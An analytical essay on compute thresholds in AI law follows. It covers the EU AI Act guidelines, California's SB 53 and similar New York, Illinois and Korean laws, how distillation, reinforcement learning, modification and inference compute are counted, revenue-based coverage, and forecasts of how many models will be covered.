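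### Scaling laws and the case for compute

Heim and Koessler, and Pistillo and colleagues, base their case for compute on scaling laws, which are measured relationships between the resources used in training and the model's loss. Loss falls as a power of compute. OpenAI researchers estimated in 2020 that for language models the exponent was about −0.05:

loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a reduction of about 11 percent. A hundred times as much reduces it by about 21 percent. Even reductions of this size have come with large improvements in what models can do, and the curve has been smooth enough for developers to plan around. This relationship holds only if the developer also increases the model's size and its data in the right proportion.

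Compute is also easy to predict. For each token of training text, a standard language model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameter. So the total is roughly:

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

A company that plans to train a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens can expect to use 6 × (4×10^11) × (1.5×10^13), or 3.6×10^25, operations. That is above the EU's threshold and below the American one.

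The link from loss to capability is looser. Pistillo and colleagues describe how early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored almost zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached about 2×10^22 FLOP, when performance jumped. Some researchers think that such jumps come from the way tests are marked. Suppose a model must get five digits right to score. If its chance of getting each digit right rises steadily from 50 to 90 percent, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 3 to 59 percent.

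Pistillo and colleagues reply that the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. This seems right for dangerous abilities, since a nerve agent recipe with one wrong step may be useless. But their reply also weakens the case for any particular compute threshold, because if a dangerous ability can appear suddenly, and at a different level of compute for each task, nobody can say that it will appear at 10^25 or 10^26. Heim and Koessler concede "high uncertainty" about the risk of models at different levels of compute. The tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds is consistent with that uncertainty.

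They would use compute as an initial filter to pick out models for reporting and testing, and base the required safeguards on the test results. They would also allow precautionary measures based on compute alone if developers could drop them later. The executive order fits this advice well, and the EU's rebuttable presumption mostly does. SB 1047 fits it less well, because a developer had to build in the ability to fully shut down the model before training it and could not avoid that duty by showing that the model was harmless.

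Both papers acknowledge that in 2024 outsiders had no standard method for checking a developer's compute total. Heim and Koessler consider this tolerable because the compute used for the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, so a count that was off by a factor of two would misplace a model by only about six months. That reasoning is fair for a regulator watching the whole industry, but less reassuring for a company whose estimate is 9×10^24 or 1.1×10^25, because whether the law applies can depend on the counting method.

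### Hooker's objection

Hooker (2024), then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold will soon select the wrong models. Hooker's examples include Falcon 180B, a large open model from 2023 that much smaller models, such as Meta's Llama 3 8B, outperformed within a year.

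This example is weaker than the models' sizes suggest. Llama 3 8B has 22 times fewer parameters than Falcon 180B, but Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, against Falcon's 3.5 trillion. By the formula above, Falcon took about 3.8×10^24 operations and Llama 3 8B about 7×10^23, a difference of about fivefold. Parameter counts, which the executive order also used in its definition, were more misleading than compute. Still, Llama 3 8B made up that difference about seven months after Falcon. Pistillo and colleagues cite research in which better algorithms were worth a doubling of compute every nine months, which would have made up less than a twofold difference in that time. Either progress was faster than average or Falcon was an inefficient model, and either would be a problem for a rule that treats all FLOP alike.

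Improvements after the main training run support Hooker more strongly. Heim and Koessler report that techniques such as fine-tuning and giving a model tools can improve it as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. Fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 percent to the total compute, and 14 percent in the largest case they knew of. A model trained with 8×10^24 FLOP would therefore have used at most about 9×10^24 after fine-tuning, still below the EU's threshold, yet it might perform like an unimproved model trained with 4×10^25 to 1.6×10^26. Developers improve their largest models in the same way, so compute may still rank models roughly correctly, but it does not show which have crossed a fixed level of danger.

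In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI reported that its o1 reasoning model solved 83 percent of the problems in a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13 percent for its earlier GPT-4o. Much of the gain came from further training on reasoning and from computation used while answering, which a training threshold does not count. Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only the main training run, partly because later stages used so little compute. Their view was reasonable given the evidence when they wrote, but it was out of date within months.

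Heim and Koessler responded to Hooker's paper, arguing that it lacked nuance about what thresholds are for. Many mistakes in a filter are tolerable if the next step is a test. This is a good reply to the complaint that compute is a poor measure of risk, because a harmless model above the line soon passes its tests. It does not answer the complaint about models below the line, because the filter excludes them from testing.

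### Whether the number should rise or fall

Hooker and the defenders of compute thresholds agree that a fixed number goes out of date, but it is unclear whether to raise or lower it. On the 2024 estimates, the compute needed for a given capability halves every nine months, so it falls sixteenfold in three years. A model as capable as one trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2024 would need only about 6×10^23 FLOP in 2027. Over the same three years, fourfold annual growth would make the largest training runs 64 times bigger.

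Lawmakers who are worried about a particular ability, such as help with a biological weapon, should lower the threshold from 10^25 operations to about 6×10^23. Lawmakers who want to monitor only the most advanced models should raise it to about 6×10^26, a thousand times the lower figure. Export officials in the 1990s had a simpler problem when they set limits for computers. Controlling a computer was pointless once shops sold it, so the limit could only go up.

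Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, in light of "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower the threshold, and more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it. The Commission can change the number itself unless Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, or six if they extend the period. This procedure is quick by European standards. The consolidated text of July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25.

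## Counting compute for models built in several steps, 2025 and 2026

A compute threshold applies to a total, so someone has to decide which computation to include. This was fairly easy when the EU drafted its AI Act. Pretraining, the long first run in which a language model learns to predict text, then took 90 to 99 percent of all training compute, according to the research group Epoch AI. Developers now build models in several steps and often use one model to help train another. Some steps make a model much more capable with little compute, and others use compute that the law does not count.

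The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025) explain how the Commission will apply the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. Their general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, with listed exceptions.

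California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets a threshold of 10^26 operations. The compute counted toward it includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law gives no further detail on what to count.

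### Further training of the same model

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, specially chosen set of data. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training makes it more likely to repeat the approaches that succeeded. Developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason through a problem before answering.

Reinforcement learning can improve a model far more than the same compute spent on pretraining. In Epoch AI's comparison of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o scored 48 percent and o1 scored 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On the hardest problems in a collection of competition mathematics, GPT-4o scored 50 percent and o1 scored 95 percent. The extra training probably took less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. But Epoch AI was not certain that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o, and part of the gain comes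 from o1's longer reasoning.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero allows a cleaner comparison, because the same model was scored at the start and end of reinforcement learning. Its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 percent, and the reinforcement learning used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

The EU and California both add this compute to the pretraining compute and weight every operation equally. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 8×10^24 FLOP and uses a fifth as much, 1.6×10^24, for reinforcement learning. The total, 9.6×10^24, is below the EU's threshold even if the model improves as much as R1-Zero did. The sum can also overstate how much the later training improved a model. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, reports that xAI used about 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4 after pretraining, apparently without a significant improvement.

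The EU's count leaves out the compute for training reward models, the separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning. California's wording does not mention reward models. They can contribute a great deal to a system's performance. OpenAI researchers partly credited theirs for a gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

### Training on another model's output

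In distillation, a "student" model learns from a stronger "teacher", either by copying the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next word or by training on text the teacher has written. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's ability with 40 percent fewer parameters and used 3 percent of its teacher's training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, cite another experiment in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute. These were small models, so the savings for the largest ones may differ.

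Developers also use models to write large amounts of training data, called synthetic data. Generating this data for phi-4, Microsoft's small language model, took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining, though Epoch AI calls this a relatively extreme case.

Generating data can take much more compute than training on it. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, learned by playing against itself and searching through possible continuations before each move. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimated that the search took about 5.4×10^13 FLOP per move and training on that move about 10^11, in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, an outside study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Counting only the training step would have missed more than 99 percent of the compute.

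Under the EU's rule, if a developer trains a model on generated data that the public cannot obtain, the compute for generating that data counts, including the compute for samples the developer threw away. A developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. The Commission excludes the compute for generating publicly available data, because developers may be unable to tell it from other public data. It also excludes the compute used to train the teacher, the model that generated the data. California's wording does not mention generated data or teachers.

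A practical argument for leaving out the teacher's compute is that if one teacher helps train ten students, adding its full compute to each would count it ten times. There is no agreed way to divide it, and Erben and colleagues found no reliable method for working out how much of a student's ability comes from the compute spent on another model. But leaving all of it out rewards developers for restructuring their training, since moving compute from the student to the teacher lets them sell a similar product with a smaller official total.

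### Building on an earlier model

A developer can also start a larger model from the parameters of a smaller one, a technique called model expansion. Because the larger model reuses the smaller one's training, it needed 20 to 76 percent less compute to reach a given performance in the experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos collected. Another technique, merging, combines the parameters of several trained models into one.

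The EU adds the compute behind all the parameters that a developer combines or reuses. Otherwise that compute would go uncounted, but the rule can cover too many models. Joining ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each does not produce a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 FLOP. For models built from existing parameters, Erben and colleagues would count only the compute of the largest component, though they concede that a developer could then hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones.

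The Commission considers a model's life to begin with its large pretraining run, and it treats everything the same developer does to the model afterwards as part of the same model, even after release. The compute for this later work also counts, so a developer whose estimate is below the threshold must keep counting as it updates the model.

### One student model and three totals

A developer might build a teacher model using 2×10^26 FLOP, then make a smaller student using 3×10^24 FLOP for pretraining, 2×10^24 for generating data with the teacher, and 4×10^24 for later training.

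| Counting rule | What goes into the total | Student's total (FLOP) | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, generated data kept private | Pretraining, generated data, later training | 9×10^24 | No, 10 percent below 10^25 |
| EU guidelines, generated data published | Pretraining, later training | 7×10^24 | No |
| California's wording, read narrowly | Pretraining, later training | 7×10^24 | No, about 14 times below 10^26 |
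| California's wording, read to include generated data | Pretraining, generated data, later training | 9×10^24 | No, about 11 times below 10^26 |
| A rule that adds the teacher | All of these and the teacher's training | 2.09×10^26 | Yes, above both thresholds |

The teacher makes up about 96 percent of the last total, so whether to include it matters far more than any other choice in the table. The student is so far below the threshold that it makes no difference here how California's wording is read.

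The student's total is much closer to the EU threshold. If the developer kept one sample in ten and the 2×10^24 covered only those samples, generating all the data would have taken 2×10^25, and the student's total would be 2.7×10^25, which is over the threshold. A further 1.1×10^24 of training after release would also take the student over it.

Publishing the generated data lowers the total. A student with a total of 1.1×10^25, including 2×10^24 for generated data, would drop to 9×10^24 without any change to the model. The developer would also be giving the data to its competitors, which is expensive but possibly cheaper than complying.

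Estimates are also uncertain. The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure, so a developer could report 9×10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true total was as high as 1.17×10^25. The developer can use the formula based on parameters and tokens, or multiply the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For example, 370,000 H100 chip-hours at half of peak speed comes to about 6.6×10^23 FLOP.

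The teacher model may itself be covered. A company that sells it in the EU has to meet the duties for a model with systemic risk, but Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer who keeps the teacher in-house and sells only the student. The Commission treats a model as being on the market if the company uses it internally for processes essential to a product or service for others. Whether training a student for sale counts as such a process is debatable. California's law covers the developer who trained the teacher even if no one else can use it, but the student would probably not need a transparency report because it is not itself a frontier model.

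### When a modifier becomes the provider

The Commission treats a company that adapts someone else's model as the provider of a new model only if the change is significant. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The spring 2025 draft had fixed limits instead, according to Pinsent Masons' *EU moves to clarify AI Act scope for gen-AI*. Under that draft, a company would have become the provider of a model with systemic risk if its modification used more than a third of 10^25 FLOP, however large the original was.

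The Commission made the limit relative because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Training on an extra trillion tokens, for example, takes ten times as much if the model has ten times as many parameters.

Suppose a company uses 4×10^24 FLOP to modify a model that is just above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. This is more than a third of the original compute (about 3.3×10^24 FLOP), so the company becomes the provider of the modified model. Because the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The company must therefore meet the obligations for models with systemic risk, but its technical documentation and summary of training data need to cover only the modification.

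The same expenditure has different effects on other models:

| Original model's compute (FLOP) | One third of it | Result of spending 4×10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 9×10^24 | 3×10^24 | The modifier becomes the provider, and the combined total of 1.3×10^25 is above the threshold |
| Just above 10^25 | 3.3×10^24 | The modifier becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk |
| 2×10^25 | 6.7×10^24 | The modifier does not become the provider |
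| Unknown, but the model has systemic risk | 3.3×10^24, a third of the legal threshold | The modifier becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk |

The last row applies if the modifier doesn't know the original compute and cannot estimate it. A company that modifies a model trained with 10^26 FLOP could normally use 3.3×10^25 FLOP before becoming a provider. When the last row applies, the limit is ten times lower.

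The rule also leaves a gap just below the threshold. If a developer trains a model with 9×10^24 FLOP and uses another 2×10^24 on it, the total is 1.1×10^25, and the developer must notify the Commission. If an independent company uses the same 2×10^24 instead, it stays under the one-third limit and does not become a provider. The model is equally capable and took the same total compute, but neither company has the duties that come with systemic risk. The developer cannot avoid those duties by hiring the second company, because work done on its behalf counts as its own.

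The one-third limit is high given the evidence on reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's scores about sevenfold using a fifth as much compute as pretraining, so an outside company could make an improvement of that size without becoming the provider. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet its test and calls the test "primarily forward-looking". A much lower limit would cover many more people. Pistillo and Villalobos counted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, at the end of 2024.

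California's law appears to exclude companies that modify existing models more often. It covers a person who has used more than 10^26 operations to train a frontier model. A company that uses 4×10^24 operations to modify someone else's model has not done that, even if the original took 2×10^26. If two unrelated companies each used 6×10^25 operations on the same model, one after the other, the model would exceed the threshold, but arguably neither company would be a frontier developer.

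### Proposed repairs and their costs

Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting an ordinary model's fine-tuning only if it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute. They wrote this for the American order of 2023, which did not mention fine-tuning. Counting all of it, they argue, would draw in the small amounts of training that developers use to make models follow human preferences. The 15 percent figure comes from a scaling law. They look for the extra compute that lowers a model's loss by 2 percent, an improvement large enough to distinguish from random variation:

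0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

The formula gives a 14.4 percent increase in compute, rounded up to 15. The result depends heavily on the exponent. With OpenAI's 2020 estimate of 0.05 instead of 0.15, the increase is about 50 percent. Loss also misses much of what reinforcement learning improves. The training behind o1 probably took less than 10 percent of its base model's pretraining compute, so it would not have counted under the 15 percent rule.

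One proposal for distillation is to cover every student whose teacher is above the threshold. This would cover the example student in both the EU and the US, but also a tiny student with little of its teacher's ability. Another proposal is to lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models, to 10^24 in the EU and 10^25 under an American limit of 10^26. The example student, at 9×10^24, would then be well above the European limit but slightly below the American one.

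The factor of ten is close to a best case. The studies they cite report savings from 60 percent, a factor of 2.5, to a factor of 50. A tenfold reduction would therefore treat some distilled models as much more capable than they are. Pistillo and Villalobos considered the burden manageable because fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model above 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2024, but they noted that distillation is cheap and that this number could grow quickly.

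Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count all the compute a developer uses on a project, including compute for teacher models and discarded training runs. If a developer trained three versions of a model with 4×10^24 FLOP each and released the best, Casper and colleagues would count 1.2×10^25 FLOP, while Erben and colleagues would count only the released version's 4×10^24. Casper and colleagues exempt models and data that others have released openly, because anyone can already use them and their compute is often unknown. A developer could exploit this exemption by releasing a half-finished model and then training it further, so they suggest still counting anything the same developer released within about six months before the project began.

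Casper and colleagues also want separate limits for cost and compute, either of which would be enough to trigger the rules. A developer who buys answers from another company's model may not know how much compute they took, but would know from the invoice what they cost. SB 1047 had a narrower scope because a model had to exceed both limits. The drawback of Casper and colleagues' approach is that developers would have to justify every exemption in an itemised report, and somebody would have to audit the justifications.

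Erben and colleagues put more weight on a count that companies can carry out. They would include compute that directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's current state. They would count the compute a frozen teacher model uses to guide the student, but not the compute used to train the teacher. They would also exclude compute spent generating text that could train other models too, which gives the example student a total of 7×10^24. They acknowledge, however, that an introductory passage of the Act lists synthetic data among the things to count. Companies would not need to track in detail steps that together use less than 20 percent of the total, unless the regulator asked. Such steps can still matter. In one experiment they cite, specialised training that took about 2 percent of the original compute raised a small model's score on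 school mathematics from 45 to 68 percent.

Erben and colleagues would require two estimates, one from the hardware and one from the model's parameters and data. For 23 models with enough published information, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They would use the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two estimates' product. If the example student model's estimates were 9×10^24 from parameters and data and 1.26×10^25 from hardware, the mean would be about 1.06×10^25, above the EU's threshold. The drawback is that companies would have to disclose details of a model's design and data that they usually keep secret.

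The proposals also conflict over safety work. Casper and colleagues would exempt activities that only reduce risks to society, so that the rules don't discourage such work. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety training because it can also improve a model's abilities, and the two effects are hard to separate. An exemption limited to testing avoids most of this problem, and the EU's guidelines already exclude evaluations that do not improve the model.

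More thorough counting would bring more companies under the rules, and Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 to keep the number manageable. Their forecasts for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007 models above 10^25. A higher threshold would let regulators concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, but the distilled student model would fall even further below it.

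All these methods rely on the developer's own figures. Regulators could look for false figures by comparing a model's test scores with its reported compute, and could protect employees who report false figures. Developers can also spread training over many sites, which doesn't change the legal total but makes it harder for outsiders to check. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to change the definitions. The Department must consider how simple the count is and whether outsiders can verify it, but only the legislature can change the law.

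### Compute used when a model answers

A model also uses compute each time it answers, a process called inference. It can use more by reasoning longer or by producing many answers and choosing the best. *Beyond Training* compared the EU's threshold, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary code and found that none of them attaches any duty to this compute. California's threshold also covers only training.

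AlphaGo Zero shows how much inference can improve performance. Without searching ahead, the finished program had a rating of 3,055, about the level of a professional player. With search and the same parameters, it reached 5,185, far above any human.

Ord applies the same reasoning to language models, where using ten times more compute for an answer can improve performance as much as using 3 to 10 times more pretraining compute. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference and performs like one trained with 10^27. Ten thousand is four factors of ten, so the range implies an effect equal to 81 to 10,000 times more pretraining, which includes Ord's thousandfold gain. The model's training compute would be a tenth of the EU's threshold, but it would perform like a model trained with a hundred times the threshold.

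The example is probably favourable. Ord notes that gains often level off after a few factors of ten and that developers need substantial research to go further. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more inference usually replaces about 100 times more training compute, after which most abilities stop improving. Mathematics and programming benefit for longer, partly because a computer can check the answers.

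Cost also limits the effect. If an ordinary answer costs a tenth of a cent, one using 10,000 times as much inference costs $10, which is too expensive for most chatbot uses but cheap for someone who needs one good answer about making a weapon. Ord therefore expects heavy inference to slow the spread of powerful AI in general but increase some risks of misuse, since more models could reach a dangerous level on a few tasks.

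Pistillo and Villalobos would convert unusually heavy inference into training compute. By their definition of efficient inference, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would normally use about 10^11 FLOP per request. If its developer used 10^14, they would multiply the training compute by 100 and treat the model as if it had been trained with 10^26 FLOP. But the right conversion depends on the task, and customers may decide how much inference to use. If anyone can download the model, its developer cannot know how much inference they use. Pistillo and Villalobos also concede that enforcement would be difficult, because hundreds of models were trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and could in principle reach the threshold this way.

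Ord suggests adding a lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, for models whose later training prepares them for heavy inference. This would be easier to apply because it depends on what the developer did before release, but it would complicate a simple rule. It might also cover most new models, since training for long reasoning has become common.

Ord does not think inference is a reason to abandon compute thresholds because, as with fine-tuning, the largest models benefit from it too. Regulators could also allow models a large amount of inference compute when testing them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models expects developers to consider inference when they assess risk, but only for models classed as having systemic risk. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would be covered only if the Commission designated it because of its capabilities. In California, legislators would have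 to change the law to cover such a model.

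## Frontier AI laws that combine compute with company revenue, 2025 and 2026

A year after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's legislature passed SB 53, a narrower law that kept the threshold of 10^26 operations. The law, in force since January 2026, places its heaviest duties on developers that pass the compute threshold and also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York and Illinois have since adopted the same combination.

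### Two groups of developers in California

SB 53 defines a "foundation model" as a model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A foundation model is a "frontier model" if its training, including later modifications by its developer, took more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". The definitions, which the California Department of Technology reproduces, also include companies that only intend to use that much compute, so a developer can know its status before training ends.

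A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators just before the bill passed, sets out what large developers and other frontier developers must do.

| Duty | Frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
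|---|---|---|
| Publish a short report with each new frontier model, giving its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and follow it | No | Yes |
| Summarise each new frontier model's risk assessments in its report | No | Yes |
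| Send the state summaries of risks from using frontier models inside the company, normally every three months | No | Yes |

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

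The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington research institute, noted that most of the law's requirements apply only to developers that pass both thresholds. Revenue helps determine which companies are covered, but the duties apply to particular models. For example, a company with $10 billion in revenue might have one model trained with 2×10^26 operations and another trained with 8×10^25. It would have to assess the larger model under its framework and publish a report when releasing it, but it would have to do neither for the smaller one, even if better algorithms had made the smaller one more capable.

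### Why legislators added revenue

According to the committee's analysis, legislators narrowed SB 53 to answer opponents' objections. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. According to Carnegie, the two thresholds are meant to cover the largest developers and the riskiest models while exempting smaller companies and less capable systems.

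SB 1047 tried to spare small companies by covering only models above a minimum training cost, which would have exempted larger and larger models as computing became cheaper. A revenue threshold avoids that problem, and a company can find its revenue in its accounts.

Revenue, however, is a less direct proxy for risk than compute. A new laboratory could raise $5 billion from investors, train a model with 2×10^26 operations and sell almost nothing for a year. It would have only the lighter duties, while a competitor with an identical model and $600 million in sales would have all the duties. The revenue test also lags, because a company whose sales first pass $500 million during 2026 becomes a large developer only in 2027.

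The legislature found in *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that additional legislation may then be necessary.

### How affiliates count

Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share its controlling owner. Adding their revenue keeps a large group from avoiding the heavier duties by putting its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary. A laboratory with $20 million in revenue is a large frontier developer if the group that owns it has $2 billion in revenue.

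The definitions mention affiliates only for revenue, while compute counts towards a "person". Under a literal reading, a group could have one subsidiary pretrain a model with 9×10^25 operations and another add 2×10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The finished model would have used 1.1×10^26 operations, but neither subsidiary would have used enough to be a frontier developer.

Courts might not accept such an arrangement. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that American law already has ways to look through corporate structures, such as the common-control tests in banking regulation and the "integrated enterprise" test in labour law. They expect these tests to work especially well here, because few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier and an artificial split would be obvious.

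### New York, Illinois and South Korea

According to Maldonado, New York's RAISE Act originally had a training threshold similar to California's, but added a minimum compute cost of $100 million and a clause covering distilled models. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both additions with California's language.

Removing the minimum cost widened the Act, because a minimum like SB 1047's would by 2026 have exempted models trained with up to about 1.8×10^26 operations. Removing the distillation clause narrowed it, so New York's law, like California's, no longer covers the distilled student model in the earlier example.

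Illinois's SB 315 and the draft of a federal bill, the Great American AI Act, also match California's definition. The laws differ more in their duties than in their scope. New York will require reports of safety incidents within 72 hours once its Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article by the trade publication The Paypers. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, a duty that California's legislators had dropped, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If a model wrongly falls below the threshold, more oversight is therefore lost in Illinois than in California.

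CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus that frontier model developers should publish safety frameworks, and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three state laws. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that states with similar thresholds could still answer the counting questions differently, so that a model is covered in one state but not in another.

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since January 2026. Its enforcement decree sets a compute threshold of 10^26 operations for the Act's safety duties, whatever the developer's revenue. The government can change the decree without a vote in parliament, which makes the Korean threshold easier to update than the American ones.

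### The argument for regulating companies

Under the American laws, revenue matters only if a model exceeds 10^26 training operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further and base coverage on the company's characteristics. Carnegie published their proposal in July 2025, shortly before SB 53 passed, and Ball has since joined OpenAI.

Part of their case is that training compute is hard to define, and they raise two problems beyond those the EU's guidelines address. First, a model might keep learning after release. If every operation that runs it then counted as training, almost any widely used model would eventually pass the threshold. Second, a developer might use a covered model to discover a better architecture, then train a new model with that architecture below the threshold. It is unclear whether the new model should be covered because of where its design came from, or what the answer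 should be if human researchers also contributed a great deal.

They also argue that some of the worst risks don't come from any single model. A foreign government could steal a developer's valuable but poorly guarded algorithm and use it to build powerful models. An employee could sabotage the systems that protect the company. A developer could run hundreds of small models, each far below the threshold, as one system. Or it could own a highly capable model that knows nothing about biological weapons and a weaker one that knows about them, and the two would be dangerous in combination.

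SB 53 requires frameworks that cover internal governance, the internal use of frontier models and the security of unreleased model weights. The list in the committee's analysis does not mention algorithms, so a company could meet every item on it and still fail to protect the algorithms that made its model powerful.

A law aimed at companies would also remove the need to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. SB 53 requires a report for a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, and developers update their models constantly. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have a covered company report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in its systems, and separately before a decision likely to bring a large gain in capability.

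Their sample trigger is research spending of more than $1 billion a year, whereas SB 53 uses revenue. Spending is the closer proxy, since it would cover a laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no sales. But it is harder to define than gross revenue, which is a standard accounting figure. Their text has to describe which research counts, and a company could dispute its reference to models with abilities "comparable to or surpassing" typical human cognition.

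The more serious objection is under-inclusion, which Ball and Ramakrishnan raise themselves. If dangerous capabilities spread widely, many companies well behind the frontier could sell models that help someone make a biological weapon. They reply that the most advanced developers would still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules. They admit they have no very good answer for everyone else, and suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. This gap is a reason to add other rules to an entity-based trigger, and to doubt that such a trigger could ever be the main defence against a small, dangerous model.

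### Forecasts of how many models will pass

A fixed compute threshold covers more models each year if developers keep using more compute. Maldonado reports that no model on the market had passed 10^26 when the Biden administration chose that threshold in 2023, and that xAI's Grok 3 became the first to pass it in February 2025. Epoch AI projects roughly 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

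*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 foundation models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26 (90 percent confidence intervals). It also forecasts that the number of new models above each fixed threshold will grow every year.

They also tested a relative threshold, which covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that this rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. A regulator with a small staff would find that steady number much easier to plan for.

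A relative threshold has drawbacks that a count of models does not show. Applying it requires knowing the size of the largest training run, which developers usually keep secret. Developers also cannot be sure in advance whether they will be covered, because a competitor's larger run can raise the threshold while they are still training. And because the threshold still depends on compute, it can miss a model that becomes powerful without a large training run, just as a fixed threshold can.

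The number of covered companies should grow much more slowly than the number of models, since one company can release many. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten American firms at the frontier in 2025. SB 53's revenue test makes use of this slower growth, because a company needs only one framework for all its frontier models, and small companies that cross the compute threshold have lighter duties.

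### Most Claude models of 2026 fell below 10^26

The forecasts assume that leading models will use ever more compute. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in a post that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some considerably less. These included models that advanced the frontier of AI capability. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the post in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

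If the older trend of fourfold annual growth had continued from GPT-4's estimated 2×10^25 operations in 2023, training compute would have reached about 1.3×10^27 by 2026. Claude models below 10^26 used less than a twelfth of that.

McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. In this view, compute still matters, but it no longer indicates which models are most advanced as reliably as outsiders assume, and capabilities could advance even faster as AI does more of the algorithms research. McCandlish therefore wants regulators to consider what models can do and how quickly AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of single training runs.

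The disclosure is limited evidence because it comes from the company and outsiders cannot check it. The word "most" also leaves room for exceptions among the top models. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, reported McCandlish's clarification that the figure includes training after pretraining, so leaving out that training does not explain the figure. Another user replied, as a guess, that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26.

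If the guess is right, Anthropic is still a large frontier developer under SB 53, because one model above the compute threshold is enough. But the duties for frontier models don't apply to its other models, however capable they are. The legislature's 2025 decision to exclude foundation models below the threshold would therefore matter much more now than it did then.

According to IT之家, McCandlish wrote that an incident involving Hugging Face, the website for sharing models, fell outside the rules because they relied on the 10^26 threshold alone. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with models below the threshold but does not require them to.

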